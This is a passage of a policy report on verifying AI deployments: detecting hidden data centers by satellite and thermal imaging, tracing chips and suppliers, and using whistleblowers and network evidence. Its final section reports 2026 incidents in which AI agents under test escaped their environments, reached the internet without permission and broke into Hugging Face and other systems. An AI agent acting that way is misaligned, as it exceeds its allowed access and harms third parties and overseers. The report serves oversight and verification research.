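An analyst first identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, which takes an image with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, based on its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI fitted the model to specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The last step is:

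IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment removes.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building lists 144,480 gallons of cooling water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

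For most estimates, the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used some of the same figures to tune the model.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model can't be used on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI accelerators.

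### Colossus 2 from above

xAI's Colossus 2 shows how well the method can work on a site that everyone knows about. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers there by August 22, 2025, enough to cool roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 in September and reached the same capacity. The company later reported in a stock market filing that its first group of chips there used about 210 MW. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives 239 MW.

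In January 2026, satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at xAI's Colossus 2, contradicting claims that the site had reached 1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated the IT power in use at 239 MW that month, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June.

Analysts can check an estimate like this against the power supply. In June, the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 could support about 850 MW of IT power and the on-site generation about 900 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. Epoch AI's figure based on the company's filing was 946 MW, so an analyst without the filing would have been 5% to 10% too low, which is close enough for most purposes.

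The same check works at the older Colossus 1. Cleanview identified 12 gas turbines of about 16.5 MW each in satellite images, or 198 MW in total. With 300 MW from the grid, the site has about 500 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would need about 476 MW with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and losses. An islanded site has no grid supply, so the capacity of its generators is an upper limit on the power its computers can use.

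None of these images shows whose models the chips run. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor both use Colossus 2, and outsiders know this because the companies announced it. Epoch AI notes that such arrangements are often secret.

### Tracking a known site and finding an unknown one

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images in two case studies. In the first, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that it had completed the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and part of the building's eastern end still had no steel frame on August 22. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped. It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then said it would complete an initial phase in December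 2026.

The second case study was Colossus 1. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, down from the 35 that an environmental group had photographed from the air that spring, so outsiders could confirm the removal without another flight. The Federation also used the images to estimate power supply. It put an unfinished substation at about 150 MW because a neighboring one of known capacity was roughly the same size, and the estimate matched the local utility's figures.

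Both sites were public knowledge before the analysis began. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centers, because even a very large data center may look too generic to identify.

Epoch AI's experience mostly supports this. Its analysts usually start with a news story, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one that they came across while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

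Epoch AI estimates that its tracker covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. The largest campuses account for much of the covered capacity, and Epoch says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW.

### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph can show that a site has chillers, but rarely whether they are running. A thermal image can show whether they are running, because equipment under load is warmer than its surroundings.

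In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal satellite image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers 3.5 by 3.5 meters, about the area of a parking space. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) explains that the image shows which substation units and cooling systems are active. One scene covers 16 square kilometers, enough to cover a whole industrial complex.

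SatVu sells these images to investors, so it has an interest in making them sound powerful. It describes which parts of the mine were active but doesn't estimate the mine's power use, so readers can't compare the image with electricity records. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although clouds block infrared light. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) lists cloud cover among the limits of thermal satellites.

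Resolution matters a great deal for small sites. The older Landsat-8 satellite has thermal pixels 100 meters wide, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill only a fifth of one. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes images at 3.5-meter resolution by day and night. One satellite can't watch a site continuously, but the company says a future group of satellites could pass over up to 20 times a day (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*).

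A thermal image like the one of Rockdale can help establish that a site has a large electrical load, but an analyst would need other evidence that the load is AI. Better cameras won't change this, because a megawatt of bitcoin-mining chips gives off as much heat as a megawatt of AI accelerators.

### Why smaller sites are harder to recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs of a data center change with its size. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, so their three sizes of roughly 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW correspond to 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents.

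| Load | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tall arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of the rest |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the ground or roof | Central chillers: 3% of all buildings |
| 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of all buildings |

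A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters, a little over a quarter of a soccer field. A building that small stands out if it has a large array of cooling towers beside it, because few do.

A 1 MW deployment has no cooling towers and uses the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices. Roughly 177,000 US commercial buildings, or about 3%, have central chillers.

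A 100 kW data center can power six AI servers, yet it fits in a 12-meter container. Its cooling looks like the air conditioning on about 2.5 million other US buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten's case for 10 MW depends on the operator choosing the type of cooling that is usual at that size, but not every AI data center uses cooling towers. The first 200 MW at Colossus 2 used only air-cooled chillers, about one for every 1.7 MW. A 10 MW site built the same way would need about six, and a large hospital might have as many.

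Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is software for detecting data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

With only four sites, software that could recognize half of all such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the software mistook other buildings for data centers.

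They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure "rests on a single open-research analysis". They think the analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. Parshall also states that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

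The estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

### Sites that already have cooling towers and turbines

The published evidence on detecting data centers at industrial sites is expert judgment. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers inside existing industrial buildings may not show the usual features, and that a nearby substation may serve something else. Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centers and concluded that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier than hiding one underwater, partly because deliveries and staff movements would look normal. Neither study tested images of such a site.

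The rest is inference, but some of it seems fairly safe. Koopmanschap and Barten's best clue, a large cooling array beside a small building, comes from statistics on commercial buildings, but that combination is common at refineries and chemical works. A plant may also have the substation and rows of generators that Epoch AI looks for. Epoch AI's cooling formula would be badly wrong there, because it would count heat from making chemicals as heat from computers. A chemical plant with seven cooling towers like those in Omaha would appear to contain a data center of about 200 MW.

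Changes over time are probably more informative than any single image. If the factory in the earlier example added 5 MW of computing, including cooling, it would need two or three chillers like those at Colossus 2. An analyst could see the new chillers by comparing images from before and after. But factories often add equipment for other reasons, and one with spare cooling capacity might not need any new units outdoors.

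Thermal images might help more if the analyst looks at one building at a time. The factory's generators would burn a fifth more fuel, and nearly all of the extra energy would end up as heat, but that increase could easily be lost among furnaces and boilers whose output changes every day. Several megawatts of new heat beside a former storage building would be more noticeable. A single GB300 rack would add so little heat that the analyst would probably miss it even when looking only at the building that houses it.

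A converted crypto mine may be even harder to recognize from its heat, because the site could give off about as much heat after its owner replaced the bitcoin-mining chips with accelerators as it did before. New liquid-cooling equipment might be the clearest sign of the conversion. To spot it, an analyst would need to know what that equipment looks like and have a good earlier image of the site.

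Large deployments are hard to hide even at an industrial plant. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would need at least 4,000 square meters for the chips and another 1,000 for cooling. Only about 50 US industrial sites could mask that much power use, so a small team could review past satellite images of every one by hand. Nobody could do that for the 235,000 sites that could host 16 H100s.

### False alarms in a wide search

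Even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms when the target sites are rare. Suppose an authority screens 30,000 candidate sites, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, and ten of them are the deployments it is looking for. If its method flags 80% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites, it will produce 8 correct flags and about 600 false ones.

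- Real targets flagged: 10 × 0.80 = 8
- Other sites flagged: 29,990 × 0.02 ≈ 600
- Share of flags that are real: 8 ÷ 608 ≈ 1.3%

Only one flag in 76 is correct, and the search misses two of the ten targets. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.03%. The rates in this example are assumed, because no published test provides real ones for industrial sites.

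Whether 608 flags are too many depends on whether the authority can visit the flagged sites. A government could visit 608 sites on its own territory if the law allowed it, since the US alone carries out so many workplace safety inspections each year that 608 is only about 2% of the total. It usually couldn't visit sites in a foreign country without that country's consent.

A second method can shrink the list. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it would keep about 6 of the 8 real targets and only 12 of the 600 false ones, so about a third of the remaining flags would be real. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest pairing satellite images with power records for this reason and treat the two as independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a cold store has both a steady electrical load and a lot of cooling equipment, so both methods could wrongly flag it. The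 pairing also can't be used for islanded sites, which have no utility records.

Images are much more useful when an authority already has a lead. If a tip narrows the search to 20 sites, one of which is the target, a site flagged by the same method is the target about two times in three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly judges that satellite and aerial images help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

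Cost is another reason to search narrowly, at least for private groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At those prices, one image of each of the 30,000 sites would cost very roughly $10 million to $100 million. A government with its own satellites would mainly need analysts' time.

The 80% detection rate is also far too optimistic for small targets. If a 100 kW deployment looks like any other air-conditioned building, the method will flag it no more often than the others, so a flag would provide no information.

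### Aircraft, ground sensors and underground sites

The main advantage of satellites over other detection methods is that they can observe a site without the host country's permission. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud. Their images show structures but not heat, so Teague and colleagues consider them most useful while a site is under construction, as they do ordinary optical satellites.

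Aircraft and drones can take much sharper images than satellites, with pixels of around a centimeter, and can photograph equipment from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to check whether a data center is running. But aircraft still show only the outside of a building, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to have much the same size limits as satellites. Aircraft also need access to the airspace, which a foreign government can refuse, although an environmental group could arrange a flight over Memphis.

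Ground sensors can pick up noise, vibration from fans and compressors, or radio emissions from the computers. They have to be close to the building, so an authority needs the owner's consent, legal powers or a covert operation. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site rather than to search for sites.

Even a clear signal may be hard to interpret. In the underwater case, Teague and colleagues found that transformers would give off a steady hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum. An industrial plant has its own transformers and motors, so the hum would be at least as ambiguous there.

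Putting a data center underground hides most of what a satellite could detect. Teague and colleagues think a data center would be easier to build in a mine than on the seabed, because technicians could reach the machines to repair them. They think an ordinary industrial building would be easier than either. Seismic sensors can detect activity below ground, but Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

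An underground site still needs electricity. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might power a large site without gas turbines or a grid connection. A private operator would be much more likely to need a fuel supply and generators at the surface, where a satellite could photograph them.

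## Tracing chips, suppliers and staff

AI accelerators at a factory or a former crypto mine must come from a handful of companies, and sellers, shippers and installers keep records of them. Those records could help expose a site with thousands of accelerators. They are much weaker evidence of a site with eight or sixteen, especially in the United States, where a domestic buyer generally doesn't have to tell the government where the chips will go.

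### From the chip factory to the site

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than hoping to detect secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain depends on so few companies. In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step, which joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

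The chain widens after packaging, as chips pass to server makers, resellers and thousands of customers. Each company normally keeps its own records.

| Step | Who keeps records | What they usually contain |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and packaging | TSMC and other contractors | Quantities, batch numbers, test results |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD and others | Serial numbers, first buyer |
| Server assembly | Dell, Super Micro and others | Chips in each server, customer, warranty |
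| Resale | Distributor or reseller | Invoice, delivery address, sometimes the intended user |
| Shipping | Freight companies, customs agencies | Declared contents, value, destination |
| Installation | Site owner, contractor, insurer | Equipment list, maintenance visits |

An investigator who has a chip's serial number could trace the chip from one company to the next. Without a serial number or a suspect, the investigator would have to search many resellers' sales records for an unusual buyer. US exporters must keep their export records for five years, but that rule doesn't cover domestic sales, such as one from a Texas reseller to a Texas chemical plant.

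Koopmanschap and Barten think a register that followed every new accelerator from the factory to a monitored site would work for deployments of any size. They accept that a small number of chips would be easier to divert in transit. The register would also need cooperation from the few countries that make the chips, and it would not cover chips already sold.

### Why an owner is not an address

Epoch AI has estimated which companies own the world's AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use its data, report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owning company. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

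These figures come from a dataset dated 2025, so they probably leave out most of the chips delivered in 2026. Epoch AI's data center tracker covered 46% of capacity in December 2026, but that figure measures how much computing is in known buildings, so it doesn't update the ownership estimate.

Knowing who owns the chips may not tell investigators where they are or what they are running. A large cloud company may spread its chips across dozens of buildings, some owned by other firms, and rent them to customers whose models it never examines. Investigators can still ask the owner, which helps if the owner cooperates.

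The untraced chips far outnumber those needed for one deployment. A million chips would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and a single server of the newest kind can run one of the strongest open-weight models. Even if researchers traced 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, the remaining 20,200 would fill about 2,500 servers. Ownership estimates can therefore put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is how Koopmanschap and Barten use them, but they can't rule out a small one.

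Sales records might be more useful if an authority looked for customers with no obvious need for accelerators. A paper mill that bought several racks of servers would stand out on a server maker's customer list. A single server would stand out less, because many industrial companies have ordinary reasons to run a model privately.

### Measuring a chip's distance

An authority could also ask a chip where it is, in effect, by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance. The reply time then limits how far away the chip can be:

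distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server that timed it. Because radio links can be faster than fiber, a cautious authority would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km. If the server were in Singapore, the chip still could not be in mainland China.

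Slow equipment and indirect cable routes delay replies, so they can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fiber estimate. Replies to several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the estimated distance of each one.

This is accurate enough to tell some countries apart, but not to identify a building. If a server in Houston received a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 200 km, an area that includes many of the refineries and chemical plants on the Texas Gulf Coast. The check works best when the owner has already declared an address, because the authority then only has to test whether the reply time is consistent with that address.

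Scher and Thiergart see the secret key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted it could answer from elsewhere, so the chip needs good protection against tampering. They also see an advantage in the method's imprecision, because a country might agree to reveal a chip's general location but not its exact one.

There is less agreement on how ready the method is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could implement the rules. The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Neither statement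 is a test result, and a workable system would need published error rates for chips behind ordinary company networks.

A site with no outside connection is harder to check, because its chips can't respond. A missing response would be informative only if the authority had a list of chips that were supposed to respond. Even then, the chips might be broken, in storage or on a private network that the owner isolates for good reasons. Someone would have to visit and count them, and a missing response would give no location beyond the last recorded address.

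### NVIDIA's tool and US law

NVIDIA already offers software that could do part of this. In December 2025, it described an optional service for monitoring a customer's accelerators. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the customer would install the software, which would estimate location from how long it takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May and is free to customers with recent data center chips.

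The service can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. NVIDIA supports this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The service is designed for owners who want to manage their own equipment, and someone hiding a deployment could choose not to install it.

Congress may soon require some form of tracking for chip exports. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days.

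The chip-tracking text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the bill in June would have covered accelerators exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) expressly avoids directing the Commerce Department to apply the rules to chips in the United States. If the final law keeps that wording, it will not help find a server at an American refinery.

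Huizenga's text lets Commerce choose how to check on exported chips. The options include timed replies to a trusted server, periodic inspections, and statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't have to. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware.

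*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes a similar version from March. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move equipment before the inspectors came. Huizenga's text uses the same word, so the criticism applies to it too. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. Commerce would have a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. If the president signed the bill this month with the longer deadline, those requirements could arrive as late as December 2027. Stronger requirements could take about four years.

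A year isn't unreasonable for writing technical rules that apply in many countries. But during that year chips could leave the factory without any required check, and a deployment needs very few of them.

### What diversion cases show

Criminal cases provide the best evidence of how people move chips when they want to conceal the destination. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* compares five federal prosecutions. The records describe buyers that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia, relabeled goods and, in one case, an inspection involving 2,107 servers. Many of the individual transaction documents would have looked ordinary because a real company had placed an order and a real shipment had left.

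The newest charges became public on December 8, 2026. An indictment accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring with other businessmen to divert NVIDIA servers to China while working on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The charges add to earlier accusations about servers made by Super Micro (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

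An older case gives a better idea of how long diversion can continue. In December 2025, US prosecutors in Houston announced that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The activity lasted about seven months, and the public learned of it about seven months after it ended. At the 2025 H100 price of roughly $31,000, $160 million would have bought about 5,000 chips, so a shipment of sixteen would have been about 0.3% of the total.

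Prosecutors often don't disclose what first made them suspicious, so it is hard to know which kind of record is most useful for detection. Singapore's government said that its investigation into servers sent to Malaysia began with an anonymous tip. Officials then examined the shipments and the buyers' statements about who would use the servers. The case suggests that these records can help investigators who already have a lead, but it doesn't show that routine checks of sales records would have uncovered it.

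Tracing chips also depends on enforcement capacity. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts hundreds of millions of dollars in diverted chips with the much smaller budget of the agency that polices exports. More staff could check more buyers, and they could use automatic location checks to decide which ones to visit first.

The comparison with a hidden industrial site is limited because smugglers have to get chips across a border in violation of export law, which creates customs records and a crime to investigate. An American factory owner can buy the same server openly, and a lawful purchase leaves no false paperwork for investigators to find.

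### Generators, cooling and network equipment

Besides chips, a large site with its own power needs turbines or engines, transformers, cooling and fast network equipment, which are also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues' count of 75 GW in binding orders, mentioned earlier, shows how much a researcher can learn from the power equipment alone.

A generator supplier usually knows the machine's serial number, the delivery address and the customer's name. The supplier may return for maintenance, and some manufacturers monitor their machines remotely. These records could reveal the power plant at an islanded site, which has no utility bill. They are less reliable when an operator rents generators or buys them used, because the original buyer is then someone else.

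No single supplier is likely to recognize an AI deployment. A factory has many uses for a gas engine, and a crypto mine may buy the same liquid-cooling equipment as an AI data center. Network equipment is more distinctive, because large groups of accelerators need fast switches and many optical cables, while Bitcoin-mining machines exchange little data with one another. If a former crypto mine orders gas engines, liquid cooling and this kind of network equipment, it has probably switched to AI computing.

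That conclusion would not show whose model the site runs, and it would apply mainly to deployments with many racks. The manufacturer of an eight-chip server has already connected the accelerators inside it, so the owner may need only an ordinary network connection. At a large plant with spare power and cooling, the owner might need no other new equipment.

An investigator would also need lawful access to business records. Police investigating a suspected crime can demand them, but an authority that only wants to know where accelerators are would need a reporting law or voluntary help. Asking suppliers to report every sale of cooling equipment would produce too many reports to handle. It would be more practical to ask them about a particular address after finding something unexplained in a satellite image or fuel record.

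### People who know about the site

A site needs people to install the servers, maintain the generators and decide what the model does. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, because people can report things that sensors can't measure, including which model a site runs and why. An operator who assigns tasks to the model knows far more than a technician, who may know only that some new servers arrived.

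*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in their effectiveness. Much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. If each person who knows has the same independent chance *p* of reporting the site in a year, then for *n* people:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

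If we assume that each person who knows about a site has a 2% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report within a year is 98% for a campus where 200 people know. For a site where four people know, it is 8% within a year and about 55% over ten years. The real difference could be larger, because someone running a secret site would choose those four people carefully. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect small facilities to leave fewer human traces.

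Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to report on internal risks and protects some of their employees who disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. Those protections mainly cover staff responsible for safety at companies that develop frontier models. An electrician at a refinery that downloaded an open-weight model would need to rely on other laws.

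General whistleblower laws often protect people who report suspected crimes or regulatory violations. US trade-secret law also gives immunity to someone who confidentially tells an official or a lawyer about a suspected violation. But running a powerful model on private computers is usually lawful, so an employee worried about a deployment might have no violation to report, and could break a confidentiality agreement by describing it.

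A reporting requirement would change this, even if hardly any secret operators obeyed it. If the law required sites above some number of accelerators to register, an employee could report an unregistered site as a violation and be legally protected. An authority would also need a secure way to receive tips and staff to assess them before sending inspectors, since a disgruntled employee could mistake an ordinary server room for a violation.

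Rewards could increase the number of tips. In 2025, two US senators proposed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants a share of the fines collected in export-control cases. Rewards may also attract false claims, and this kind would do little to help detect a lawful domestic site, because there would be no fine to share.

### Privacy, cost, older chips and resale

The strongest case for location checks is that they reveal less than an inspection would. A server can time a chip's reply without receiving information about what the chip is computing. If the results leaked, though, repeated checks could show competitors or foreign governments where a company is expanding. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms. For domestic chips, leaving delivery records with sellers and letting investigators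 request them for a specific case would expose less than putting every address in one government database, but it would make a broad search slower.

Cost is probably a minor obstacle to record-keeping. Assuming registration cost $10 per chip, covering all 20.2 million would cost about $200 million. That is a lot for a small agency, but $10 is only 0.03% of what an H100 cost in 2025. Visiting sites or replacing chips that lacked secure keys would be far more expensive.

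Older chips are a bigger gap. H100s and H200s can run Kimi K3, but NVIDIA doesn't offer its integrity check for them. A manufacturer might add some kinds of location check through software, but the owner would have to install the update. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a separate secure processor to existing chips, but inspectors would have to find the chips first. Huizenga's text doesn't cover gaming cards because it applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. Chinese accelerators come through a supply chain that US companies don't control.

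Resale makes the records less reliable each year. When a data center replaces its accelerators, the old ones may pass through several brokers, and the designer's files may still list the first buyer. Huizenga's text would cover transfers within foreign countries but would not direct Commerce to regulate resale in the United States. A rule could require sellers to record each new owner, as many countries do with cars. A buyer who planned to hide a server would not report the purchase, but investigators could start with the last honest seller, who would have recorded the sale.

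## What network activity and cyberattacks give away

An operator who buys a server lawfully and powers it from an existing plant may create no record that an authority would notice. The first sign of the deployment may be an attack on someone else's computers. Victims can sometimes tell that an AI agent attacked them, and defenders can often identify the model with a well-designed decoy. This kind of evidence has not led investigators to a hidden site in any public case. In the best-documented attack of 2026, the victim learned who was responsible because the operator contacted them.

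### Three views of the same attack

In an AI-run attack, a model decides what to do next and a program called a harness carries out its commands. Three outsiders can each observe part of this. If the operator rents the model, the company hosting it receives every request. The internet provider can see which addresses exchange data and how much, but encryption hides most of the content. The victim sees what the commands do to its systems.

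Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account from a hosting company. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. It based this estimate partly on the pace of the activity, which reached several operations a second.

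Each request looked like routine security work. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the commands would also have looked normal to the targets, like those of a busy engineer, and that only the whole sequence revealed an attack. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It could not see whether the group was also using other companies' models.

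If the group had run an open-weight model on its own accelerators, nearly all of this evidence would have stayed with the group.

| What Anthropic had | If the operator runs the model itself |
|---|---|
| The text of requests and replies | Only the operator has it |
| The pace of the whole campaign | Each victim sees the pace of its own attack |
| A view of about 30 targets at once | Victims have to compare notes |
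| Accounts it could link and ban | There are no accounts |
| The power to cut off the model | Nobody outside the site has it |

Without Anthropic's records, the targets might have treated one campaign as 30 unrelated incidents, if they noticed anything at all.

The carrier also loses some evidence when a site runs its own model, because the data that a site renting a model would exchange with an AI company's servers can stay inside the building. That traffic would be small in any case. One B300 server can process 4.2 billion tokens a day, which at about four bytes per token is 17 GB of text. This averages 1.6 megabits a second, about a third of what a single high-definition video stream uses.

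A carrier might still notice what the agents do, such as contacting many addresses or moving large amounts of stolen data. In the closest public example, the network's owner rather than a carrier detected the activity. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems in July 2026. The transfers came from AI agents AISI was testing. Even an islanded site, which generates its own electricity, needs a network link to attack anyone directly.

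### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

Also in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so the case shows how quickly an operator and a victim can find each other when the operator isn't trying to hide.

OpenAI had several warnings before agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, then resumed testing two days later.

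Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it on July 16. Its logs contained more than 17,000 events, and it concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish. But Hugging Face acknowledged in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the system used, or whether the attacker was renting a model or running an open-weight one.

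OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, though nothing yet linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Because each company held only part of the evidence, they did not make the connection until nine days after the first break-in.

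Other organizations found similar incidents that summer. AISI noticed the data transfers in its incident three days into a test, and OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. The agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at the test, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let a model break into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

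Anthropic searched its old test records because of OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Willison dates the earliest of these to April. In August, Anthropic examined some records the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

Live alerts revealed some of these incidents within days, while others were found in old records only months later. The operator's own records were essential in every case, and someone hiding a deployment would have no reason to search them or publish the results. Outsiders can still learn a good deal once they know where to look. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, uncovered many previously unknown actions by the agents using only public information, but OpenAI had identified itself as the operator two months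 earlier.

### Recognizing an AI agent

To tell an AI agent from ordinary attack software, investigators look for an attacker that responds as quickly as a program but understands what it reads the way a person would. Speed alone isn't enough, because ordinary attack software can be just as fast.

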